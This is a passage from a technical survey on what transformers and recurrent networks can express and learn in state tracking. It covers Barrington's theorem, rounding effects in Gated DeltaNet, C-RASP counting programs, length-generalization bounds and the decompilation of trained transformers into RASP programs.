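The table combines results proved or collected in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* with some from Mishra and colleagues and some from *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026). Network depth is fixed unless noted otherwise.

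| Architecture | Assumptions | State tracking it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | Fixed precision | Exactly R-trivial |
| Softmax attention | Fixed precision except inside the attention sum | Part of aperiodic |
| Hard attention to one position | Ties go to the leftmost position | R-trivial |
| Averaging hard attention | Log precision; TC0 ≠ NC1 | Exactly soluble |
| Softmax attention | Log precision; TC0 ≠ NC1 | At most soluble; exact level unknown |
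| Transformer with depth proportional to $\log n$ | Depth grows with the input | All finite |
| Diagonal state-space model | Finite precision, no negative values in $A$ | Exactly aperiodic |
| Diagonal state-space model | Log precision; TC0 ≠ NC1 | At most soluble |
| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | Fixed precision with rounding | All aperiodic and some soluble; exact level unknown |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | Fixed precision; a fixed prefix before the input | All finite |
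| Non-linear recurrent network | Finite precision | All finite |

Depending on the assumptions about precision and attention, what transformers can compute ranges from the lowest level of the hierarchy to the soluble level. With fixed precision, transformers with softmax attention can detect whether a symbol has occurred but can't in general find the most recent assignment to a variable. The class in the second row, which coincides with the counting language C-RASP on these tasks, doesn't contain the flip-flop either. Transformers with averaging hard attention and log precision can handle both reassignment and modular counting.

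It isn't obvious which idealization best describes a real transformer. Real networks use a fixed number of bits, as the first row assumes. But they also have a maximum input length, and up to that length their bits may be enough to compute the averages that the log-precision results assume. If the log-precision results apply, weights that solve parity and cycle navigation exist, so Delétang and colleagues' transformers must have failed on those tasks because of training.

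### Why five objects are too many

The argument that fixed-depth transformers can't solve the S5 word problem rests on David Barrington's 1989 theorem that the problem is NC1-complete. The easy half of the proof is showing that the problem is in NC1. A circuit can combine the reorderings in pairs, as in the tree method for parity, in a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$.

Conversely, a method for solving the S5 word problem can be used to evaluate any circuit in NC1. Barrington replaced each gate with a sequence of reorderings of five objects. The sequence as a whole leaves every object in place if the gate outputs 0 and moves all five around a single cycle if it outputs 1.

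An input bit needs only one reordering, which is a cycle $\sigma$ if the bit is 1 and "do nothing" if it is 0. For a NOT gate, we add $\sigma^{-1}$ at the end of the sequence, which cancels $\sigma$ if the sequence produced it and otherwise leaves the cycle $\sigma^{-1}$.

The AND gate is the clever part. Suppose one input has a sequence that produces $\sigma$ when it is 1, and the other has a sequence that produces $\tau$. We run the first, the second, the inverse of the first and the inverse of the second:

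$$\sigma\,\tau\,\sigma^{-1}\,\tau^{-1}$$

If the first input is 0, both $\sigma$ and $\sigma^{-1}$ become "do nothing", and $\tau$ cancels with $\tau^{-1}$. If the second input is 0, $\tau$ and $\tau^{-1}$ become "do nothing", and $\sigma$ cancels with $\sigma^{-1}$. If both are 1, the result depends on the choice of cycles. Let $\sigma$ be (1 2 3 4 5), which moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3 and so on, and let $\tau$ be (1 3 5 4 2). Applying the four reorderings from left to right gives (1 3 2 5 4), which is again a cycle of all five objects. The output therefore has the same form as the inputs, up to relabelling the places, and can feed into the next gate. We can build OR gates from AND and NOT.

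Each level of the circuit makes the sequence at most four times as long. A circuit of depth $d = c\log_2 n$ becomes a sequence of at most

$$4^d = n^{2c}$$

reorderings, which is polynomial in the length of the input.

Suppose that some fixed-depth, log-precision transformer solved the S5 word problem at every length. Since such transformers are in TC0, constant-depth circuits with majority gates could solve it too. We could then solve any other problem in NC1 by writing down its sequence of reorderings and giving it to these circuits as input. Each reordering depends on just one input bit, so writing the sequence adds only constant depth. TC0 would then contain all of NC1, and the two classes would be equal. So no such transformer exists unless TC0 = NC1.

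The construction fails for soluble groups. Nested commutators $\sigma\tau\sigma^{-1}\tau^{-1}$ in such a group all equal the identity after a fixed number of levels, so the result would no longer depend on the inputs.

According to Mishra and colleagues, tracking chess moves and evaluating programs are at least as hard as the S5 word problem. They describe such tasks as strictly beyond transformers, but that conclusion depends on the same unproved assumption and concerns inputs of unlimited length. If a transformer with 60 layers could carry out one round of pairwise combination in every two layers, it could complete 30 rounds, enough to combine a billion reorderings. If a large transformer fails on a few hundred, Barrington's theorem doesn't fully explain the failure.

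### Is TC0 different from NC1?

Most complexity theorists expect that it is, but no proof had appeared by early December 2026. In August, Yang and colleagues called it a 40-year-old open problem, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* still treated it as an assumption in November. As of August, researchers couldn't even rule out that polynomial-size TC0 circuits solve every problem in NEXP, a much larger class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

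The status of such questions can now change quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on two complexity theorists' blog, ranked the result as the year's most important in the field so far. The result concerns circuits that compute polynomials by adding and multiplying, so it doesn't separate TC0 from NC1. No title in the theoretical computer science section of *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from an OpenAI model as of October 7, announces that separation either.

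Widely used assumptions can also turn out to be false. The exponential-time hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from it before OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP (Aaronson, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

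If TC0 and NC1 were equal, the argument about S5 would no longer rule anything out. Fixed-depth transformers still might not be able to solve the problem, because they might compute only some of what TC0 circuits can. The fixed-precision results in the table would still hold, since they don't assume that TC0 and NC1 are different.

### How much depends on rounding

Parity in linear recurrent networks shows how a small change in the arithmetic can overturn an impossibility result. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, give a network with a single number $h$ as its state. It starts at 0, stays the same when the input is 0, and changes when the input is 1:

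$$h_t = -h_{t-1} + 1$$

This turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the network implements the two-state automaton for parity. The factor −1 is a negative eigenvalue.

Without negative eigenvalues, the state can't keep alternating during a long run of 1s. Suppose the update on a 1 is $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + 1$. The state goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 and approaches 2, so after enough steps a network with finite precision can't distinguish an odd number of 1s from an even number. If the factor is 1 instead of 0.5, the state can count the 1s, but it grows without limit, and the network needs more and more bits to store it. Grazzi and colleagues extended this reasoning to all linear recurrent networks whose matrices have only non-negative real eigenvalues, including the usual form of DeltaNet, and concluded that none can compute parity at every length.

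Their experiments fit the theorem. Diagonal networks were trained on strings of up to 40 bits and tested on strings of 40 to 256 bits. Networks whose factors had to lie between 0 and 1 did no better than guessing, while those whose factors could go down to −1 scored perfectly.

But the theorem assumes that the network multiplies without rounding, as *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* points out. That paper constructs a Gated DeltaNet with non-negative eigenvalues that recognizes $(aa)^*$, the language of strings with an even number of a's and no other symbols. On each a, the network multiplies its state by

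$$A = \frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix} 16 & 12 \\ 12 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

whose eigenvalues are 0 and 1. The network stores every number as a whole number of 25ths and rounds each product to the nearest 25th. In these units, it starts at (9, 8). The first new entry comes from 16 × 9/25 = 5.76 and 12 × 8/25 = 3.84, which round to 6 and 4 and add up to 10. The second comes from 4.32 and 2.88, which round to 4 and 3 and add up to 7. The next a turns (10, 7) back into (9, 8) in the same way. The state alternates forever, and the network can tell whether the count is even by looking at the difference between the two entries, which is 1 or 3.

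With exact arithmetic, the first a would take the state from (9, 8) to (9.6, 7.2), and every later a would leave it there. All of the alternation comes from rounding errors. The same network could compute parity on strings that also contain 0s by setting $\beta_t$ to 0 whenever it reads a 0, which leaves its state unchanged.

The order of operations also matters. If the network added the exact products and rounded only the sum, the state would move from (9, 8) to (10, 7) and stay there, because the next sums, 9.76 and 7.32, round back to 10 and 7. Neural network hardware often adds products at higher precision before rounding, so this construction might not work on a real chip.

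In the same paper, trained Gated DeltaNets without negative eigenvalues succeeded on self-reference tasks, which involve updates such as x = x + 5. The construction proves that rounding could make this possible, but not that the trained networks relied on rounding.

There are loopholes besides rounding. For linear networks more general than Gated DeltaNet, the paper gives an example that recognizes $(abab)^*$, an even number of repetitions of "ab", with exact arithmetic and no negative eigenvalues. Its matrices for a and b have only the eigenvalue 1, but their product is a rotation that returns to its starting point after six repetitions. If numbers wrapped around to 0 on overflow, a network could also count modulo a number just by adding. For softmax attention with fixed precision, adding floating-point numbers from left to right can be enough for the network to recognize languages above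 the R-trivial rung, though never beyond the aperiodic one.

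## On which tasks do transformers generalize to longer inputs?

Transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that a short program can solve by counting symbols and comparing the counts. They can also express tasks outside this set. For example, some weights compute parity at every length, but ordinary training almost never finds them.

### RASP and the length-generalization conjecture

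In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. For each position in the input, "select" chooses a set of positions, such as all those with the same symbol, and "aggregate" averages a value over them, as an attention head does. Other operations do arithmetic at each position separately, as the MLP does. A program is a fixed list of these operations, and the same list has to work for every input length.

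Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) that transformers are likely to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in RASP-L, a version of RASP that limits the use of position numbers. According to the summary in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), their experiments fit this conjecture. Transformers generalized on counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol, and copying strings in which no symbol repeats, but failed on addition, parity, and copying strings with repeats. An induction head can copy a string without repeats by finding the current symbol's earlier occurrence and retrieving the symbol after it. If the symbol occurred several times, matching it isn't enough to identify the right occurrence.

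*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large, randomly initialized transformer may not find a solution easily just because a short program exists, since it mixes many computations together chaotically. Another problem with the conjecture was that RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task had no short program.

### Programs that only count

C-RASP is simple enough for such proofs. At each position, a C-RASP program can do four things:

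- test which symbol is at that position;
- count the positions so far, including the current one, where some condition holds, written #[condition];
- add counts together and compare the results with each other or with constants;
- combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

The program gives its answer at the end of the string. It has no operation for looking up the previous symbol or the most recent occurrence of something.

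Here is a program for the Dyck language with one type of bracket:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{opens} &= \#[\,\text{“(”}\,] \\
\text{closes} &= \#[\,\text{“)”}\,] \\
\text{violations} &= \#[\,\text{closes} > \text{opens}\,] \\
\text{accept if}\quad & \text{opens} = \text{closes} \ \text{and}\ \text{violations} = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

On the string "())(", it computes these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
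|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Closes lead? | no | no | yes | no |
| Violations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The totals match at the end, but the closing brackets were ahead at position 3, so the program rejects the string.

This program fits into two transformer layers. The first layer uses the averaging construction that matched the trained transformers of Bhattamishra and colleagues, and its MLP flags each position where the result is negative. A head in the second layer averages the flags, and the average is zero only if there were no violations. The program is therefore also a hypothesis about the mechanism transformers learn.

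A C-RASP program can compute majority with one comparison of counts, but no C-RASP program can compute parity. C-RASP therefore correctly predicts that transformers generalize to longer inputs better on majority than on parity, while the Chomsky hierarchy predicts the reverse.

### A guarantee for an idealized learner

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) proves that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs on every task with a C-RASP program. For each context length $n$, the learner considers transformers of any width that can read up to $n$ symbols. It keeps those that give the right output on every input of up to $n/2$ symbols, then picks one whose complexity score is within $1/n$ of the lowest among them.

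The score adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the size of the weights and some related quantities, plus a penalty for attention that depends only on position. Without this penalty, a network might needlessly attend to a distant position, and short training strings would never reveal the problem.

The theorem states that once $n$ is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to $n$ symbols, which is twice the training length. If the task has a C-RASP program, it has a solution whose score stays below a fixed bound for every $n$. Infinitely many transformers score below that bound, but they implement only finitely many different algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, so training on long enough strings rules them all out.

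Gradient descent, by contrast, uses only a sample of strings and adjusts one network step by step instead of searching for the simplest network that fits. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that standard training doesn't include their complexity score, but they argue that the usual initialization tends to keep the positional penalty bounded in wide networks. Unlike ordinary transformers, theirs also multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of the input length.

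The theorem doesn't specify how large $n$ has to be. For tasks without a C-RASP program, the evidence that real transformers fail to generalize comes mainly from experiments.

### Which regular languages have a counting program?

Yang, Veseli and colleagues proved that the regular languages in C-RASP are exactly those that cascades of automata for one-bracket Dyck languages of bounded depth can recognize. Each of these automata moves up at "(" and down at ")", and enters a permanent failure state if it goes below zero or above its maximum depth. They replace the units of the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, by which every finite automaton can be built from flip-flops and simple groups, because neither flip-flops nor nontrivial simple groups have C-RASP programs.

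They also gave an algorithm that decides whether a regular language is in C-RASP, in time polynomial in the size of the language's monoid. A researcher can therefore predict whether a transformer will generalize to longer inputs on that language before training one.

One version of the algorithm works directly on the automaton. For each group of states that can all reach one another, it assigns a whole-number weight to every symbol and tracks the running total. The total is useful only if the weights along every loop (a path from a state back to itself) add up to zero. Otherwise, repeating a loop with a nonzero sum would push the total past every threshold in the program, and the comparisons would stop changing. If every loop adds up to zero, the total depends only on the current state and can help identify it.

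Once such totals distinguish some of the states, the program can count symbols under conditions that involve those states, and these new counts may distinguish more states. The language has a C-RASP program if and only if this process eventually separates all the states.

### Why the flip-flop is hard

Suppose the symbols a and b write values to a flip-flop and e does nothing. An automaton needs only two states to tell whether the last write was a or b. Writing a when the stored value is already a leaves the state unchanged. This transition is a loop, so the weight of a must be zero. The same argument applies to b and e. Since all the weights are zero, the total never changes and the process stalls immediately.

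*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du et al., 2026) gives an example with colored balls in a bag. If a plan may add a red ball only when there isn't one and remove it only when there is, then additions and removals alternate, and subtracting one count from the other shows whether the ball is there. If a plan may also add a ball that is already there, with no effect, then "add, add, remove" leaves the bag empty, while "add, remove, add" leaves a ball in it. The counts are the same in both cases, so the network has to find the last action.

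Sarrof and colleagues proved that, for a fixed set of objects, a counting program can verify plans if every action changes everything it lists as an effect. Their version of C-RASP also allows limited use of positions. They showed that some planning problems contain the flip-flop when actions don't have to change everything they list as an effect, and their experiments agreed with the theory.

The expressivity construction described earlier needs only one layer for the flip-flop, but it uses hard attention with scores that rise with position. Softmax attention gives every older write some weight, so if the scores stay within a fixed range, enough old writes will outweigh the newest one.

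### Two languages that look almost the same

The language $(ab+bbaa)^*$ consists of the strings made by joining any number of blocks "ab" and "bbaa", and $(ab+aabb)^*$ is the same with "aabb" in place of "bbaa". Both are star-free, and their automata look very similar, but only the first has a C-RASP program. Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from each language, and only those trained on $(ab+bbaa)^*$ generalized to longer strings.

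Give each a the weight +1 and each b the weight −1, so that every block in both languages adds up to zero. In $(ab+bbaa)^*$, the total is −1 at two different points in the longer block, after "b" and after "bba". The program has to distinguish them, because the next symbol must be b at one point and a at the other. A second count does this:

$$\#[\,b \text{ and total} = -1\,] \;-\; \#[\,b \text{ and total} = -2\,]$$

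This is 1 after the first b of "bbaa" and 0 at every other point in a valid string.

In $(ab+aabb)^*$, the total is 1 after "a" and also after "aab". To look for a count that separates these points, give a weight to each of the four possible steps: $w$ for an a that raises the total to 1, $x$ for an a that raises it to 2, $y$ for a b that lowers it to 1, and $z$ for a b that lowers it to 0. Each block must add up to zero:

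$$w + z = 0, \qquad w + x + y + z = 0$$

Therefore $x + y = 0$. The new count is $w$ after "a" and $w + x + y = w$ after "aab", so it is the same at both points whatever the weights are.

The reason is that $(ab+aabb)^*$ contains a hidden flip-flop. From either of the two points, reading "ba" leads to the point after "a", and reading "baab" leads to the point after "aab", so these strings act as write operations that erase whatever came before. This can't happen in $(ab+bbaa)^*$, because any next symbol valid at one of its two points is invalid at the other.

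A language can lack a counting program even without a hidden flip-flop. In $(ab+bba)^*$, the weights of a and b would have to add up to zero in both "ab" and "bba". Since "bba" has one more b, both weights must be zero, which leaves nothing useful to count.

For a language with a counting program, the argument suggests looking for the program's counts inside the network. In a transformer trained on $(ab+bbaa)^*$, a researcher could probe for the running total and the second count, then overwrite each to see if the predicted state changes. Other programs may solve the same task, so failing to find these counts wouldn't refute the theory.

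### The test on 125 languages

Yang, Veseli and colleagues tested their classification on 125 regular languages, including examples from earlier work and many they generated systematically. For each language, they trained transformers to predict the automaton's state after every symbol. The training strings had up to 50 symbols, and the test strings had up to 500.

The transformers had no positional encodings, and a separator followed each symbol. They made predictions only at the separators, so they couldn't read the latest symbol from the current position. This matters for a language such as "strings that end in b", where the last symbol determines membership. If symbols that do nothing can appear in between, the task becomes a flip-flop.

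Accuracy stayed near perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages in C-RASP, but fell rapidly on the others. Using 100,000 strings instead of 10,000 didn't change this pattern, and neither did training on strings of up to 200 symbols from 50 more complex languages.

For each language, Yang, Veseli and colleagues tried at least 54 combinations of network size and learning rate. Among those with perfect accuracy at the training lengths, they chose the one that did best on the longest test strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random initializations, stopping once five networks were perfect at the training lengths, and plotted the best of the five. The successes therefore show that training can find a general solution, but not that it usually does. This procedure also makes the failures more convincing, because even the best of many attempts failed to generalize. Averages over the five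 networks showed the same overall separation between successes and failures.

The training data also included the automaton's states, which gave the networks more information than a yes-or-no label would. This may explain why the results appear to conflict with those of Butoi and colleagues, who trained transformers to classify whole strings and found that they did poorly on Dyck-(2,3). That language has a C-RASP program, which can compute the nesting depth and then count the brackets of each type at each depth.

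Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell also used classification, and concluded that transformers fail on every language above the R-trivial rung, the lowest on the ladder of state tracking. Yang, Veseli and colleagues point out that their own training was different and that only three of Li and Cotterell's languages were above that rung but still in C-RASP.

### How long do the training strings need to be?

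*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no computable formula can take the size of a C-RASP program and return a training length sufficient for generalizing to longer inputs, even for programs with just two levels of counting.

The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. No algorithm can decide this for all equations. For any such equation, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of x's, y's and other symbols in it form a solution. Suppose we could compute a sufficient training length, so that any two different programs of a given size disagree on some string up to that length. We could then try all strings up to that length to check whether our program differs from one that rejects everything, and so whether the equation has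 a solution.

The result concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with networks that generalize after training on strings of 50 symbols. There is also a computable bound on the necessary training length for a restricted version of C-RASP that can add counts but not subtract them. A program in this version can test for "at least three a's" but not for "more a's than b's". This version has the same power as transformers with fixed precision throughout. The necessary training length is at most exponential in the size of the program, and some programs need strings that long.

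For transformers with fixed precision, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, worked out how the length of the training strings trades off against their number. Let $N$ be the number of random training strings, $K$ their maximum length, and $s$ the number of symbols in the alphabet. With high probability, the error rate on longer strings is at most

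$$\frac{\rho B}{N \cdot a(K)}, \qquad a(K) = \Pr\!\left[\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\right]$$

Here $\rho = s/(s-1)$, $B$ depends mainly on the sizes of the networks, and $C$ is a length by which any difference between the learned function and the target must have appeared. The binomial probability $a(K)$ is the chance of at least $C$ successes in $K$ attempts that each succeed with probability $1/s$.

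Suppose $s = 2$ and $C = 20$. Then $a(K)$ is about one in a million when the maximum length is 20, and about 0.56 when it is 40. Doubling the length lowers the bound as much as using nearly 600,000 times as many strings would. Increasing the length further helps much less, because $a(K)$ can't exceed 1. Henry and colleagues also found in experiments that, with a fixed number of training symbols, using longer strings could be much better than using more strings.

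The size of the program matters too. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider bounded parity, the language of strings with an even number of a's and no more than $2k$ of them. This language is in C-RASP for every $k$, because a program can list the allowed counts (0, 2, 4 and so on up to $2k$), but the list grows in proportion to $k$. A program for "more than $k$ a's" only needs to store $k$, which takes about $\log k$ bits. Zetzsche and colleagues proved that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the size of the program, so the bound is exponential in $k$ for bounded parity but only polynomial in $k$ for the threshold task.

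They trained the same four-layer transformer on both tasks and tested it on strings two to three times as long as the longest training strings. On the threshold task, accuracy was at least 93.8% for every $k$ up to 64. On bounded parity, it was nearly perfect at $k = 2$ but fell to 84.2% at $k = 8$ and 74.2% at $k = 64$. The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that bounded parity needs exponentially many strings. From $k = 16$ upwards, the networks didn't fit the training lengths perfectly, so part of the problem was learning the task itself. Still, the results support the original conjecture's requirement that the program be short, because the existence of a counting program that has to list every case is a poor predictor of generalization.

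## Do trained transformers run the programs the theory describes?

Small transformers that generalize to longer inputs often run the programs the theory describes. In 2026, researchers recovered short programs from ordinary trained transformers on 17 of the 22 tasks where the networks generalized, and several of these programs match ones that theorists had already proposed. When researchers can't recover a program, it is harder to say what the network is doing.

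### Extracting automata

One way to connect a network with a symbolic machine is to extract an automaton from it. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) did this with L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a string belongs to the language, using the network's classification of the string as the answer. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a string on which it fails.

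Running the network doesn't directly answer the second kind of question, whether a proposed automaton matches it. Weiss and colleagues divided the network's state space into regions and treated each region as one state, which gave them a second automaton. They ran both automata on the same strings. When the two disagree, either the proposed automaton is wrong and L* receives a counterexample, or a region is too coarse and the method splits it.

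Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, extended this to one-layer transformers, using the vector at each position after the last layer as the state. They trained some networks to predict which symbols could come next, using only valid strings of about 32 symbols. For the language $(01)^*$, the textbook automaton has a state for strings that have already broken the rule. The extracted automaton had no such state, and it described the networks much better than the textbook one. Because every training string was valid, nothing in training had taught the networks to keep track of violations.

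The method was more misleading for the language of even-length strings. It extracted the textbook two-state automaton, and the networks agreed with it perfectly on strings of about 10 symbols. Agreement fell to an F1 score of 0.88 (1 is perfect) on strings of about 100 symbols, slightly below the score for calling every symbol valid. The search had ended without testing a string long enough to reveal the difference.

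The activations were more informative. In a related experiment, Adriaensen and Maene found that networks that generalized well usually had a separate direction in the final layer for each state of the automaton. Networks trained to recognize even-length strings had these directions only on strings no longer than those in training, and networks trained on parity never had them.

### Compiling programs into weights

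*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Each operation becomes the part of a transformer that it mirrors, and each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. Because the compiled network's mechanism is known, researchers can check whether an interpretability tool finds that mechanism. Lindner and colleagues call such a check a "minimum bar", since compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones.

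They also tried to make the compiled networks more realistic by training a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The training penalized any departure from the original output at each layer. Despite this penalty, a compressed sorting network that reached almost perfect accuracy had layer outputs with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. The compiled network had used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a number, whereas the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single quantity.

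Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) added loops to this approach in *ALTA* by using the same weights in every layer. Their parity program passes the running parity one position to the right per layer, so a string of $N$ bits takes $N-1$ layers. The existence of such a program doesn't show that training would find it.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, used training to find the program but restricted its form. Each of their basic attention heads reads named variables, attends to a single position and writes its result to a new variable. These choices are soft early in training so that gradient descent can adjust them, and they gradually harden until the network can be printed as Python code. On a small task that involved looking up earlier letter-number pairs, the learned code contained an induction head. But the network was constrained to be a program, so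 this result doesn't show whether an ordinary transformer becomes one.

### Rewriting an ordinary transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with transformers that had no such restrictions. They trained small GPT-2-style models and converted them into programs in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP. D-RASP keeps the softmax attention of real transformers, and a restricted version of it can express exactly what the counting language C-RASP can.

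The conversion relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. At the start, the vector at position $i$ is $E t_i + P p_i$, where $t_i$ marks the token, $p_i$ marks the position, and $E$ and $P$ are the embedding matrices. If $Q$ and $K$ produce a head's queries and keys, its score for attending from $i$ to $j$ splits into four terms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j + t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_j \\
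+\;&p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j + p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_j
\end{aligned}
$$

Each matrix in brackets is a readable table. The first, for example, lists how strongly each token attends to every other token. The head's output splits the same way, into an average of tokens and an average of positions. Repeating this split layer by layer gives one variable for every path that information can take through the network.

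Layer normalization gets in the way. This standard operation rescales the residual stream before each attention or MLP part:

$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta$$

The denominator on the left depends on the whole vector, so each path's contribution depends on all the others. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues replace it with a learned constant, as on the right, so that each path's contribution can be added separately. If this replacement changes nothing, the program computes exactly what the network does.

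The program is also very large. In a network with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, because a variable can skip the heads or pass through any of the four, and each of these five results can then skip the MLP or go through it. The two starting variables become 20 after the first layer, then 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head needs a line for every pair of variables it can read, so the four heads in the fourth layer, which read 2,000 variables, need 16 million lines alone.

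### Cutting the program down

The next step removes whatever the network doesn't need. The method puts a trainable gate on each connection, and closing a gate replaces the information passing through it with a learned constant. Training balances closing as many gates as possible against keeping the output close to the original network's. To avoid writing out the full program, the method first prunes connections between whole components, then individual paths, and finally individual terms in the attention scores.

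It then tries to replace the remaining learned matrices and MLPs with entries from a library of simple operations, or primitives. One primitive attends to the previous position, another attends to positions that hold the current token, and a third keeps only the largest entry of a vector. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the attention-score operations, 30% of the output projections and 19% of the MLP operations. People have to interpret the rest from tables and sample inputs.

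*Match accuracy* is the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every scored position. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if match accuracy is at least 0.9, and they choose the shortest program that reaches this threshold. The threshold is strict, since a program that agreed with the network 99.9% of the time at each position, independently, would match on only about 90% of strings with 100 scored positions.

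The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols, and the match was measured on random inputs of up to 150. In the table, a task counts as generalizing if the best network scored at least 90% on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols.

| | Generalized | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

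The largest reduction was for finding the most frequent letter in a string. A four-layer network's program shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three, which average the tokens, use the averages as scores, and pick the highest. A one-layer network's program shrank from 56 lines to the same three.

These results describe selected networks. For each task, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained a network with each of the 108 combinations of their settings for depth, heads, width, learning rate and dropout, and kept the one that generalized best. They also retrained one architecture from ten random seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks on which networks generalized. All ten networks generalized on finding the most frequent letter, but only one did on counting from one number up to another.

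Some of the successes are also less impressive than others, because the programs for three of the nine decompiled languages use no attention. In strings of the form $(10)^*$, for instance, the current symbol determines what can come next.

### Brackets without a stack

The program of the one-layer network trained on brackets nested at most four deep uses neither a stack nor a textbook automaton, though either would work. Because the language has one type of bracket, the automaton would need a state for each depth from zero to four, plus one for failure.

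A single head averages over everything so far, including a marker at the start of the string. This gives the relative frequencies $f_{\text{start}}$, $f_{\text{(}}$ and $f_{\text{)}}$. The MLP then decides what can come next:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{“(” allowed if}\quad & f_{\text{(}} - f_{\text{)}} < 4 f_{\text{start}} \\
\text{“)” allowed if}\quad & f_{\text{(}} > f_{\text{)}} \\
\text{end allowed if}\quad & f_{\text{(}} = f_{\text{)}}
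\end{aligned}
$$

| Input so far | $f_{\text{start}}$ | $f_{\text{(}}$ | $f_{\text{)}}$ | "(" allowed? | ")" allowed? | End allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | yes |
| | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | yes | no | yes |
| (() | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | yes | yes | no |
| (((( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | no | yes | no |

After averaging, a depth of 4 becomes a smaller number the longer the string is. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its frequency shrinks at the same rate and serves as a unit of measurement.

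No primitive matched this MLP. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues inferred the three inequalities from its outputs on sample inputs, so the inequalities are a human interpretation, though a well-supported one.

The training task partly explains why the mechanism is so simple. The C-RASP program for brackets needed a second layer of counting to track whether closing brackets had ever outnumbered opening ones. This network receives only valid strings and predicts only the next symbol, so it doesn't need to keep track of past violations. A researcher who knew the language but not the training task would probably have predicted a more complex mechanism than the one the network learned.

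The networks for maximum depths of 2 and 12 use the same idea but with more steps. Some of their attention gives opening and closing brackets unequal weights, and later operations compensate for the difference. Wen and colleagues had already found that very different attention patterns can solve bracket tasks.

### Copying, sorting and even lengths

For copying a list without repeats, the method produced an induction head automatically, using only primitives. Suppose the input is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 23. Its program works as follows:

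1. The first head has stored at each position the token before it, so the position of the 6 also holds a 23.
2. The second head looks for a position whose stored token equals the current token, 23, and finds the 6.
3. The network outputs 6.

A special rule retrieves the first number at the start. No number follows the 9 in the input, and a constant bias then makes the network end its answer. Theorists had proposed this program to explain why transformers can copy lists without repeats.

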